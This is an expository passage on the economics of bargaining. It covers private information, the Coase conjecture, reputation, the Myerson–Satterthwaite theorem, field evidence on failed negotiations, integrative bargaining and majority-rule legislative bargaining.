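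Private information may explain Kennan's puzzle of why the two sides don't skip a strike and settle at once. A firm that says it can't afford a wage rise may have to sit through a strike to prove it, because a more profitable firm would pay to avoid one. The union doesn't know at the start how profitable the firm is, so it can't agree then to the settlement a less profitable firm would reach after a strike. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2002), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, call such differences in information an appealing explanation for inefficient bargaining.

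### A seller that can't stick to its price

In the last example, A has to keep asking for 50 cents for seven rounds, which may be hard. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the hour is worth nothing to A and up to $1 to B, but that A can make a new offer after each refusal. If B refuses to pay 50 cents, A learns that the hour is probably worth less than that to B and is tempted to ask for 25 cents. B can foresee this, so it may refuse to pay 50 cents even if the hour is worth 60 cents to it.

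If B's decision depends only on its value and the current price, and both agents have the discount factor δ, A's best opening price is

s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, A opens at 24 cents, and B accepts if its value is at least 76 cents. After each refusal, A cuts its price by about a quarter. A's average revenue is 12 cents, less than half of what it would make if it could commit to one price. If offers come much faster, so that the discount factor is 0.99, A opens at 9 cents.

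According to the economist Ronald Coase, a seller in this position competes with its own future prices. He conjectured that as the time between offers shrinks, the price falls to the buyer's lowest possible value and the two sides agree almost at once. This is known as the Coase conjecture. Faster offers reduce A's gain but increase the two agents' combined gain. They realise 75% of the possible gains if A makes a single final offer, 88% if A makes repeated offers with a discount factor of 0.9, and 95% if the discount factor is 0.99.

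However, the argument doesn't cover every equilibrium. B's value may be as low as A's here, so long delays are possible if B's decisions also depend on past offers. Faster bargaining also can't solve the problem when both sides have private information about their values, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies at any speed.

### Pretending to be obstinate

Two bargainers may know exactly what a deal is worth to each of them but not how stubborn the other is. Roger Myerson adapted the Coase conjecture to this uncertainty by replacing the low-value buyer with one who insists on a fixed share and never accepts less. If A is known to be flexible but B might be stubborn, a flexible B can pretend to be stubborn. When offers are frequent, A gives in almost at once, even if B is very unlikely to be stubborn.

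In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that either side may be obstinate. Suppose A and B are dividing the 12 hours again, and an obstinate agent always demands eight. Flexible agents also demand eight, and each waits for the other to give in. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains that neither wants to reveal that it is flexible, because this basically means admitting defeat.

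Suppose a day's delay destroys 10% of a deal's value. An agent that gives in gets four hours, so it loses 0.4 hours by waiting another day. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has about a 10% chance of giving in that day, which would bring four extra hours. In equilibrium, each side therefore gives in at a rate of about 10% a day. If one agent in 100 is really obstinate, the standoff can last up to 46 days, after which only obstinate agents are left. Two obstinate agents never agree, but they meet in only one of every 10,000 negotiations.

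The delay causes a much larger loss than these rare impasses. Since a flexible agent is willing to give in at the start, its expected gain is worth only four hours. Together, the two agents get the equivalent of about eight hours, a third less than they could have had. The loss in this example would be almost the same if only one agent in a million were obstinate, although the longest possible wait would be longer.

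A more modest demand puts an agent in a stronger position. Suppose A asks for seven hours while B still asks for eight, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. B now loses less by giving in, because it would get five hours instead of four. In equilibrium, B gives in immediately 60% of the time, and A's expected gain rises from four hours to about 5.8. If the chance of obstinacy were one in a million, B would give in immediately 94% of the time.

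Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as obstinate agents become very rare, provided that those agents might make a rich enough variety of demands. Each side's share is then inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future, as in Rubinstein's model with short rounds. Delay can remain when obstinate agents aren't rare, or when they all make the same extreme demand.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types. The data were qualitatively consistent with the theory, including its prediction that subjects would imitate these types.

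### Why the starting point matters

When one agent owns something another wants to buy, the owner has reason to overstate how much it values the item, and the buyer has reason to understate how much it does. Both misreports favour no sale.

McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to divisible goods, such as an amount of pollution. They assume that each side's private information is the size of its gain or loss, with every size in a range equally likely. If no equilibrium is efficient, the most efficient one never has more trade than the efficient amount, and sometimes has less. In a special case with quadratic utilities, every equilibrium has too little trade on average.

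Suppose a factory and its neighbour have private information and bargain over how much the factory may pollute, from none to the maximum it wants. The efficient amount is, on average, half of the maximum. They agree on less than that on average if the neighbour has the right to clean air, and on more if the factory has the right to pollute. According to the Coase theorem, bargaining without transaction costs leads to the same efficient amount whoever holds the right. McKelvey and Page conclude that the theorem doesn't extend to bargainers with private information.

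Shared ownership can remove the problem. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners who own roughly equal shares of something can arrange for whoever values it most to buy out the others. Suppose A and B each own half of the hour. Neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so its reasons to overstate and to understate the hour's value partly cancel out. The agents now need a total of only 1/12 of a dollar to make honesty worthwhile, while the average gain from giving the whole hour to the agent that values it more is 1/6 of a dollar. They can submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder then buys the other's half at a price based on the average bid.

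### Escapes from the theorem

Having more traders can greatly reduce the gains lost to private information. Satterthwaite and Williams studied a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, in which the bids and asks determine a single price. With more traders, a buyer's bid is less likely to set the price, so the buyer has less to gain from bidding low. If all values between 0 and $1 are equally likely, a buyer bids half of its value when there is one trader on each side, and six-sevenths when there are six. The best possible procedure loses 5.6% of the gains with two traders on each side and 0.69% with six. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994) that the loss shrinks with the square of the number of traders, so doubling the number of traders cuts it to roughly a quarter. This helps agents that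 trade interchangeable hours, but not two agents that can deal only with each other.

An outside subsidy works but is expensive. In the example with one hour, an outsider would have to spend nearly 17 cents per negotiation to raise the total gains by less than 3 cents. The rest of the money would go to A and B.

If the agents' values are correlated, a mediator can use each agent's report to check the other's. For example, A and B may both value the hour highly when computing is scarce. The mediator can offer each agent a bet on what the other will report, with terms under which an honest agent breaks even on average and a liar loses. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, credit Preston McAfee and Philip Reny with showing that such bets can bring the outcome as close to efficiency as desired. But the bets may have to be very large when the correlation is weak, and the mediator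 must know exactly how the values are related.

Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that agents care only about their average gain in money. They show that efficient trade is often possible when agents dislike risk or when their wealth affects how much they would pay, as long as their private information doesn't affect their utilities too much. This result is more relevant to selling a house than to selling an hour of computing, because the stakes in the computing sale are small compared with the agents' wealth.

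The theorem can also fail if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always allows it. If every value in between has even a small probability, full efficiency is impossible again. But when those values are very rare, the fixed price still captures nearly all of the gains.

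Finally, the agents might be able to prove what they know. Suppose that the hour is worth nothing to A, that B can show A a contract that reveals its value, and that they would split any known gain equally. If A assumed that a silent B would value the hour at 50 cents on average, it would charge 25. A buyer with a value below 50 would then show its contract to pay less. The remaining silent buyers would have an average value of 75 cents, so A would charge them 37.5, and those below 75 would also reveal their values. This continues until only a buyer with the highest possible value has no reason to show its contract.

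The argument fails if some buyers have no proof, because a high-value buyer can then stay silent and pass for one of them. B may also keep quiet if it fears that A will use the information to take the whole gain instead of half. Programs that could make their disclosures conditional on each other might reduce this risk. An agent's lowest acceptable price also often depends on plans and judgements that it has no documents to prove.

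## Why do people fail to agree?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that private information can make it impossible to secure every worthwhile trade. It doesn't establish how many worthwhile trades people lose in practice, or how many of those they could have saved. Both are hard to measure because when a buyer and a seller part without a deal, an outsider usually can't tell whether any price would have suited them both.

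### Haggling over used cars

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) gets around this problem by using records of about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American auction houses. The buyers are car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Each seller sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid is below that price, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller, usually by telephone, with the bid as the opening offer. The seller can accept, walk away or make a counteroffer, and the two sides then alternate until one accepts or walks away.

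The auction is evidence of what buyers would pay, because a bidder has no reason to drop out before the price reaches what the car is worth to them. Sellers' replies to the opening offer limit what the car could be worth to them. A seller who accepts $6,000 values the car at less than that, and one who walks away values it at more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could be in either group. Larsen estimates that when the opening offer is about $1,000 below what one would predict for the car, 56% of sellers accept and 20% walk away, so between 56% and 80% value the car at less than the offer.

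The method assumes that sellers never walk away from an offer they would be better off accepting. If some walk away out of irritation, they look like sellers who value the item highly, so Larsen's figures understate the number of good deals lost.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. For cars sold by dealers, Larsen estimates that the buyer valued the car more than the seller did in 82–87% of negotiations, but only 65% ended in a sale. So 17–22% of negotiations failed even though a deal would have benefited both sides. For cars sold by institutions, the figure is 20–24%. The abstract of Larsen's 2014 working paper, which has the same title, gives the combined range of 17–24% of negotiating pairs. The published abstract says that a deal would have benefited both sides in over half of the failed negotiations. Both abstracts describe the same result, but "over half" is slightly too strong for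 dealers' cars, where the share is 48–64%.

These failed negotiations destroyed 17–23% of the possible gains on dealers' cars and 12–20% on institutions' cars. For dealers' cars, the average loss was between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation. By comparison, the buyer and seller pay the auction house about $300 in fees per car, according to Larsen (2019) in *The losses from failed negotiations*.

Private information alone explains very little of this. Larsen calculated that if buyers and sellers knew only their own values, the best possible procedure would fall short of full efficiency by just $9–59 per negotiation. In the earlier example of an hour on the machine, the best procedure lost almost 16% of the gains because the agents were often unsure whether a trade was worthwhile. But car buyers usually valued the car much more than the seller did, so an ideal procedure would have to give up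 only some trades with small gains.

Larsen suggests three sources for the rest of the loss. The traders may be in a bad equilibrium. For example, if buyers refuse every counteroffer, sellers have no reason to make one, so they accept the opening bid or walk away. Taking turns making offers may also be inefficient in itself. And the ideal procedure may be unrealistic, because it requires traders to know how values are distributed and to understand why honesty is in their interest.

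A simpler procedure, in which sellers name a single final price, would do nearly as well as the best feasible one. The expected gains would be $2,344–4,999 per negotiation, compared with $2,397–5,029 under the best feasible procedure and $1,993–3,933 in actual bargaining. But buyers would get less than they do now, and the number of sales might not rise. The auction house earns most of its money when cars sell, so it has little reason to make the change.

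Larsen adds that the other causes also stem from incomplete information, and that many of them might disappear if the traders knew each other's values. The $9–59 is the loss that no procedure could avoid, not the total loss that would disappear if the traders had no private information.

### Consumers on eBay

Ordinary consumers seem to miss a larger share of mutually beneficial deals than used-car dealers, who bargain for a living. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2025) studied offers and counteroffers on eBay and found that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations ended in impasse even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

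In their 2023 draft, Freyberger and Larsen put the figure at 35% and showed how they calculated it. For one popular phone, 26.6% of negotiations ended in a sale. They estimated that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 46.5% of negotiations, based on the offers people accepted and refused and some mild assumptions about how offers relate to values. At least 43% of the worthwhile deals therefore failed. Across the 44 products in the draft, this minimum ranged from 13% to 53%.

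The eBay figures are percentages of only those negotiations in which a deal was worthwhile, while the 17–24% for cars is a percentage of all negotiations. Larsen's estimates for dealers' cars imply a failure rate of 21–26% when only negotiations with a worthwhile deal are counted, as in the eBay figures.

In the draft, the minimum failure rate was higher when buyers had more experience or sellers had more reviews, so inexperience does not easily explain the failures. The rate was 10 percentage points lower when sellers used a feature that automatically accepts offers above one secret price and rejects those below another. Sellers who choose this feature may differ in other ways, so this does not show that automation prevents impasse.

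People on eBay also seem to care about what looks fair. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* shows that they often propose a price halfway between their own last offer and the other side's current one. The other side is more likely to accept this midpoint than some offers that would give it more money. For example, if a seller is asking $100 and a buyer has offered $60, the seller might accept $80 but refuse $83. The seller may prefer equal concessions, but a seller with no interest in fairness might also refuse $83 because it suggests that the buyer is keen and would pay more.

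### What strike records can test

*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares three types of strike model with the findings of American and Canadian studies. In a screening model, the union gradually lowers its demand, and more profitable firms accept sooner. In a signalling model, a firm endures a strike to show that it can't afford much. In a war of attrition, each side keeps to its demand and waits for the other to give in.

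The models make different predictions about how often strikes occur, how long they last and what wages follow. In screening and signalling models, longer strikes should end in lower wages, because less profitable firms hold out longer. In a war of attrition, either side may eventually give in, so a long strike need not favour the employer.

*Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2002) sets out a signalling model for calculating the length of a strike. Suppose that, over a three-year contract, an hour of labour is worth between $38 and $42 to a firm, with every amount equally likely. Only the firm knows the amount, and neither side earns anything during a strike. Ignoring interest, the union's best opening demand is about $20 an hour. A firm that values the labour at more than about $40 accepts at once. A firm that values it at $39 offers $19.50 after a strike of about four weeks,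 and one that values it at $38 offers $19 after eight weeks.

A firm at $42 could copy the firm at $39 and save 50 cents an hour in wages, but it would lose four weeks of production. Spread over the contract, that loss comes to about 59 cents an hour, so the firm prefers to settle. If the union were less certain, with possible values from $36 to $44, the longest strike would last about 16 weeks.

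Early models of this kind assumed that a union without a contract had to strike. Cramton and Tracy also let the union hold out, working at the old wage while bargaining continues, and report that this greatly improves the fit with the data. The union strikes only if the higher wage it expects makes up for the greater cost of a strike, so it has more reason to strike when inflation has eroded the old wage. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* concludes that strikes are more likely after real wages or unemployment fall. However, workers may be angrier after a fall in real wages, so this pattern can't by itself show whether they strike as a calculated threat or out of a sense of injustice.

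Other evidence is mixed. Tracy's *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* found some support for the private-information view in major American contract talks from 1973 to 1977. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* found that a screening model performed poorly when the dispute wasn't about wages. For strikes over several issues, the best model combined waves of strikes with elements of a war of attrition. The Canadian results make sense if a firm's profits limit the wage it can pay but have less to do with whether it will recognise a union.

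### Why some lawsuits go to trial

A trial costs both sides money they could have shared by settling. Litigants settle about 95% of civil disputes, according to *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), but the failure to settle the other 5% still needs explaining.

Many people who refuse to settle end up worse off than if they had accepted. *More Than a Feelin’* (2015) cites a study by Randall Kiser and colleagues in which 61% of plaintiffs who turned down an offer and went to trial won less than the offer. Only 24% of defendants would have done better by settling, but they lost an average of $1,140,000 by going to trial, compared with $43,100 for the plaintiffs. These figures don't prove that the decisions were bad. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $200,000 can sensibly refuse $50,000, even though they will probably lose at trial.

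Two sides may go to trial because they expect different verdicts. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $50,000, the defendant expects $20,000, and going to trial will cost each side $25,000 from that point. The plaintiff should accept anything over $25,000, and the defendant should be willing to pay up to $45,000, so they can settle for an amount in between. If going to trial will cost each side only $10,000, the plaintiff wants at least $40,000 and the defendant will pay at most $30,000. A settlement is possible only if the gap between their forecasts is smaller than the total costs they would save.

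*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies that attribute trials to mutual optimism of this kind. This optimism can arise without bias. If both sides make honest errors, some plaintiffs will guess too high while their opponents guess too low, and those disputes are the most likely to reach court. Looking only at trials would therefore make litigants seem more biased than they are. But across all disputes, honest errors should cancel out, and plaintiffs who have seen the same evidence as defendants should not expect larger awards.

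*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment that can be used to tell the difference. Business students were randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a car and motorcycle collision. All of them read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed to settle, the defendant had to pay the plaintiff $30,560, an amount a judge had already chosen. The results counted towards the students' grades. Before negotiating, the students also guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy.

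About half of the pairs also received a note that litigants often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, with instructions for each student to list the weaknesses of theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Talks ending in impasse | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

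The students had a self-serving bias, a tendency to read the evidence in their own favour. Private information and honest error cannot explain the gap of almost $22,000 in the first group, because everyone had the same evidence and the students were given their roles at random. The smaller gap in the second group is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Differing forecasts still don't fully explain the impasses. Among the ten pairs that failed to settle, the forecasts differed by $41,800 on average. Negotiating for the full half-hour would cost a pair at least $50,000 in fees, so a typical pair had room for a deal at the start, even by its own forecasts. As a pair spent money on fees, it had less left to save by settling, so the room for a deal shrank. Some students may have been waiting for a concession, or may have refused terms they considered unfair.

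Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues found that people who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Reading the evidence before learning which side they would be on did help. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) used a computer laboratory to repeat the experiment that varied when people learned their role. They also found fewer settlements when people knew their role from the start, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

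More information can make people's views of fairness more biased. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate wages under the threat of a costly strike. Pairs with more biased views of fairness had longer strikes, and background information about the dispute increased the bias, perhaps because it gave each side more facts to select from. Professionals show the bias too. Babcock and Loewenstein report evidence of it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers as well as law students.

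### Agreement at the last minute

Litigants often settle on the day of the trial. Babcock and colleagues suggest that this is when the two sides finally confront the weaknesses of their cases, and that listing those weaknesses earlier could lead them to settle sooner.

Agreements also come late when no trial is pending. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported in 1988 that a large share of agreements in their bargaining experiments came just before the deadline. This deadline effect can occur even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose A and B must divide the machine's 12 hours by noon and lose nothing by waiting until then. Each demands eight hours. An agent that gives in early gets four, but one that waits may get eight if the other gives in first, so both wait until the last moment.

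At the deadline, they must choose without seeing what the other does, and the payoffs are the same as when both tried to commit themselves to eight hours. If both give in, each gets six. If only one does, that one gets four and the other gets eight. If neither does, both get nothing. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, one negotiation in nine again fails, and every agreement comes at the deadline. Moving the deadline to the evening would delay the agreements without making failure less likely.

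### Which causes would affect any agent?

An agent that reads a case file the same way whichever side it represents would not have a self-serving bias. Two such agents could still forecast different verdicts if they had seen different evidence. People also overlook good deals because they assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them, but this error does no harm when price is the only issue.

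Programs that bargain for people could refuse unfair offers, as people do. If someone would rather lose $20 than accept an insulting price, their program should refuse that price too, even though it can't feel insulted.

The signalling model of strikes doesn't rely on human weaknesses, and the failures at the deadline also occur between agents that make no errors.

The used-car losses are harder to classify. The unavoidable part would affect any traders with the same information, but it is only $9–59 per negotiation. If the rest comes from a bad equilibrium, better reasoning by one trader would not remove it. A seller may see that counteroffers could save many deals, but gains nothing by making one if buyers refuse them all. The traders would have to change what they expect of each other, or adopt a different procedure together.

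## What changes with several issues or more than two parties?

So far, A and B have bargained over one thing, such as the hours on a machine or the price of an hour. Most negotiations cover several issues, and many involve more than two parties. Extra issues give the agents more ways to gain from a deal, though the agents may not find them. Extra parties make the result harder to predict, and it then depends heavily on whether everyone has to consent.

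### Trading one issue for another

Suppose A and B must divide a computer's processor time and its storage. All the processor time is worth 8 to A, and all the storage is worth 2. For B, these values are reversed. Half of either resource is worth half as much, and both agents get 0 without a deal. If they split each resource equally, each agent gets 4 + 1 = 5, but if A takes all the processor time and B takes all the storage, each gets 8.

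Logrolling means conceding on an issue that matters less to you in return for a gain on one that matters more. Bargaining that looks for such trades is called integrative. The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If B also valued the processor time at 8 and the storage at 2, A's and B's utilities would add up to 10 however they divided the two resources, so no trade could benefit both.

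All four rules compared earlier (utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian) lead to the full trade here, so A and B don't have to settle which rule is right. Unequal bargaining power also makes little difference. To get more than 8, A would have to take some of the storage, and B would lose four times what A gained. The weighted version of Nash's rule therefore leads to the same trade unless one agent's weight is above 80%.

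### Why negotiators miss these trades

People often start a negotiation with the fixed-pie error, the belief that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found evidence of it in people's numerical estimates, their ratings and what they said while thinking aloud. Many became less biased as they negotiated. Those who kept missing or underestimating the possible joint gains did worse. If A held this belief, it would assume that B also cares mainly about the processor time, and would think that 5 each was the best fair deal available.

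What negotiators learn in the first few minutes seems to matter most. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) report that after five minutes, the comments of biased negotiators already differed from those of accurate ones in six ways. People who learned about the other side's interests early also earned more than those who learned later. This may partly be because quick learners are better negotiators in other ways.

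Negotiators can also overlook an issue on which both sides want the same thing. Suppose A and B would both like maintenance on Monday, but each assumes the other wants Friday. They might compromise on Wednesday, which is worse for both. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number of negotiators settled for worse deals because they didn't notice their interests were completely compatible. This error appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-pie error.

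Negotiators may be afraid to look for a trade even when they suspect one exists. Raiffa warns in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that sharing information to find joint gains can weaken a negotiator's claim to a good share of them. Suppose A truthfully states its values, and B falsely replies that its own are the same, so A believes there is nothing to trade. B then asks for all of the storage and three eighths of the processor time. This looks fair because each agent gets 5 by the stated values, but B gets 8.75 by its true values. Compared with the honest trade, B gains 0.75 by lying and A loses 3. If both agents fear this, they may say nothing about their priorities and split everything in half.

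Large organisations can also miss trades because of how they divide up the work. Raiffa imagines two countries with 100 issues to settle, in four groups of 25, such as economics and security. If a separate team handles each group and tries to reach a balanced settlement, nobody trades a loss on economics for a gain on security. In the example of A and B, one team would split the processor time and another would split the storage, so A and B would get 5 each. Raiffa recommends that each team instead bring back a range of efficient deals, from very good to very bad for its own side, so that a coordinator can choose between them with the other groups in mind. This is a lot of work, because 25 issues allow more than 33 million agreements even if each issue has only two possible answers.

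### Procedures for finding better deals

A can avoid asking B about its priorities by offering several packages that are all worth the same to A. For example, it could offer to take

- all of the processor time and none of the storage,
- seven eighths of the processor time and half of the storage, or
- three quarters of the processor time and all of the storage.

The three packages are each worth 8 to A, but they are worth 8, 4.25 and 0.5 to B, so B chooses the first. If A offered every package worth 8 to it, B's favourite would always be on the Pareto frontier. Otherwise some other deal would be better for both, and A could give its extra gain to B, creating another package worth 8 to A that B liked more. According to the *post settlement settlement* page of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, simultaneous offers let a negotiator make proposals without signalling a commitment to any of them.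 A reveals how it trades one issue against the other, and B reveals which package it prefers, but neither has to reveal the least it would accept.

A mediator can also write a single draft and keep revising it. Starting from an equal split, the mediator might suggest that A give up a quarter of the storage for a quarter of the processor time. Both agents would go from 5 to 6.5, and a second swap of the same size would bring them to 8. The agents only have to tell the mediator whether each draft is better than the last. An agent could still reject an improvement in the hope of a more generous one.

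Raiffa helped found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre meant to ease Cold War tensions, and describes how negotiators from 12 countries wrote its charter this way. Solly Zuckerman, the mediator, combined their proposals into one draft with many details left open, and the negotiators adjusted it until everyone could accept it. Only the location needed a vote. They also agreed that no point was final until they had settled all of them, which made it safer to concede a point early. Vague wording helped them get past some disagreements but caused trouble later. When a French legal expert asked what the charter meant by "modern societies", the question held them up for three months. Raiffa thinks the problem was so trivial that each side expected the other to give in.

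Raiffa also proposed that negotiators look for improvements after reaching a deal. He called this a post-settlement settlement, and Weiss explains it in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* If A and B have already agreed to split everything, (5, 5) becomes their new disagreement point. They can then discuss their priorities more safely, because either can insist on keeping the first deal. However, B could still lie about its priorities and take all of the improvement. Agents that expect a second round may also bargain harder in the first, because the first deal is the starting point for the second.

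These methods help agents find a trade, but they don't remove the problem of private information. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single good, and the result can change when there are two. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents who can trade two different assets for money. If the assets are worth more together than apart, some procedure may secure every worthwhile trade when each agent owns one, because an agent can value completing the pair much more than the other values keeping its single asset. No procedure can do so when one agent owns both. If the assets are worth less together than apart, securing every worthwhile trade is possible when one agent owns both but impossible when each owns one. Some of these results require that an agent could be worse off with both assets than with one, which may be true of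 patents with maintenance fees but not of storage that an agent can leave empty.

Figueroa and Skreta also mention earlier work that comes close to full efficiency by linking many independent decisions. Suppose A and B have 100 things to divide, and everyone knows that each agent cares strongly about roughly half of them. A mediator can require each agent to name exactly 50 as important. A can't claim that everything matters, so it does best to name the things it cares about most.

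### Three agents who must all agree

Adding parties does not necessarily make it harder to find good trades, though deciding how to divide the gains is harder. Montgomery (2020), in *Research*, reports a study in which groups of several negotiators did as well as pairs at finding effective agreements. Laurie Weingart, one of the researchers, says this is because a negotiation with several parties breaks the fixed-pie assumption.

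Suppose A, B and C can each use the machine for all 12 hours, and each gains 1 per hour. They alternate offers as in Rubinstein's model, but a proposal needs everyone's consent, and the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal. All three have a discount factor of 0.9. Ray shows that they agree at once on nearly equal shares if they use stationary strategies, meaning that they judge each offer only by its terms and ignore the history of the talks. The proposer must give each of the others 90% of what a proposer gets, because either of them could refuse and become the proposer one round later. The proposer therefore keeps 4.29 hours and the others get 3.86 each. All three shares approach four hours as the rounds get shorter.

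Bargaining between two agents has only one equilibrium, even if their strategies can depend on past moves. Ray sets out an argument by Maria Herrero and Avner Shaked that, with three agents, any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is above one half.

Suppose that in one equilibrium, everyone expects A to get ten hours and B and C to get one each, and the agents punish anyone who departs from this division. If B refuses and proposes another division, such as four hours each, A and C can't both get more than six hours. One of them gets six or fewer, so it refuses and demands all twelve hours, which are worth 10.8 to it after the delay. The other two accept because whoever refused would be punished next. B ends up with nothing, so it does better to accept its one hour at the start. The same threat stops A from asking for 11 hours.

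The punishment doesn't work with two agents because B would only have to win over A, which it could do by offering A slightly more than 10.8 hours. With three agents, B can't offer that much to both A and C.

If the agents vote simultaneously, even very impatient ones can support any division, as an exercise from Ulm University (2013) asks students to show. If B and C each expect the other to veto a proposal, neither can change the result by voting for it. *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (Carvalho, 2015) describes one equilibrium in which the players settle only after several rounds and another in which they make proposals forever.

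These equilibria show that patience and rationality alone are not enough to ensure that three agents split equally, or agree at all, though real agents seem unlikely to follow such an elaborate system of punishments without having discussed it. *Sequential Share Bargaining* presents a different procedure, which settles the agents' shares one after another. It still requires unanimous consent, but it leads to a single outcome and immediate agreement.

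### When a majority is enough

David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) sets out the standard model of bargaining under majority rule. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If a majority votes for it, the talks end. Otherwise, a new round begins.

Squintani's *Models of Elections* derives this for stationary strategies that treat all agents alike. Suppose A, B and C are dividing the machine and lose nothing by waiting. Before anyone knows who will propose, each expects four hours on average, so each will vote for any proposal that gives it at least four. If A proposes, it needs only one other vote. It therefore offers four hours to B or C, chosen at random, keeps eight, and gives the third agent nothing.

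These numbers are consistent. Each agent has a one-in-three chance of proposing and getting eight hours, and a one-in-three chance of getting four as the partner, so its average is 8/3 + 4/3 = 4 hours.

B accepts half as much as A keeps because refusing is risky. A new proposer might leave B out. In a group of n members, where n is odd and the discount factor is δ, each of the (n − 1)/2 partners gets δ/n of the total, and the proposer keeps

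1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

Without discounting, the proposer gets two thirds in a group of three and three fifths in a group of five, and the share approaches one half as the group grows. The share is larger when members are impatient, because they accept less. As with unanimity, many other results are possible if strategies can depend on past play. In a group of five, any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is above 0.875.

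The proposer is weaker if other agents can amend its proposal. Suppose that after A proposes, the group picks B or C at random, and that agent can either put A's proposal to a vote or replace it with a new one. If the agents lose almost nothing by waiting, A offers its partner 4.8 hours and keeps 7.2. But half the time the group picks the agent that A excluded, which then proposes a division that excludes A. A therefore averages 4.8 hours, compared with eight when nobody can amend its proposal.

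Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared bargaining with and without amendments in a laboratory and found longer delays and more equal divisions when members could make amendments. Britz and Gersbach (2026) conclude in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that with amendments, delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn originally predicted.

### How much power proposers have in practice

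Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed data from all majority-rule experiments on this model up to 2018. Three findings fit the theory: the most common proposal gave a share only to as many members as it needed to pass, proposers asked for more than they offered others, and most groups agreed without delay.

The size of the proposer's share fits the theory less well. In a 2020 working paper, Baranski and Morton note that earlier results suggest a moderate proposer advantage, well below the predicted one. They also find that proposers asked for about the same share whether delay cost them little or a lot, although the theory predicts that they should ask for more when it costs a lot.

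Retaliation may explain part of the gap. After a group rejected a proposal, members who had disliked their share tended to punish the proposer in later rounds. A proposer who expects this has more to lose from a rejection and so has reason to offer more. The model excludes this kind of retaliation because it assumes stationary strategies.

In an experiment by Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel, letting voters exchange messages moved the results closer to the prediction. Voters used the messages to compete for a place in the majority and to try to get others excluded. This competition helped the proposer and didn't make the outcomes fairer.

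### Holdout and exclusion

When an agreement needs everyone's consent, any member can withhold its own to get a larger share. This is called holdout, a term labour economists also use for working under an expired contract. Majority rule weakens the threat because the group can go ahead without a stubborn member, but for the same reason it can leave a member with nothing.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more votes a decision needs, the less likely it is to harm any one member, but the more time the group wastes on bargaining. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested the argument with Oxford students who divided £20 in groups of three. The money shrank by 10% after each failed round. In theory, the proposer should keep 70% under majority rule and give 30% to one partner, or keep 40% under unanimity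 and give 30% to each of the others. The theory also predicts that groups will agree in the first round under either rule.

Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule, partly because a proposal needed three votes instead of two and partly because individual members were more likely to reject an offer. Divisions under unanimity tended to be more equal, and everyone got something. In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that larger groups rejected more proposals under both rules.

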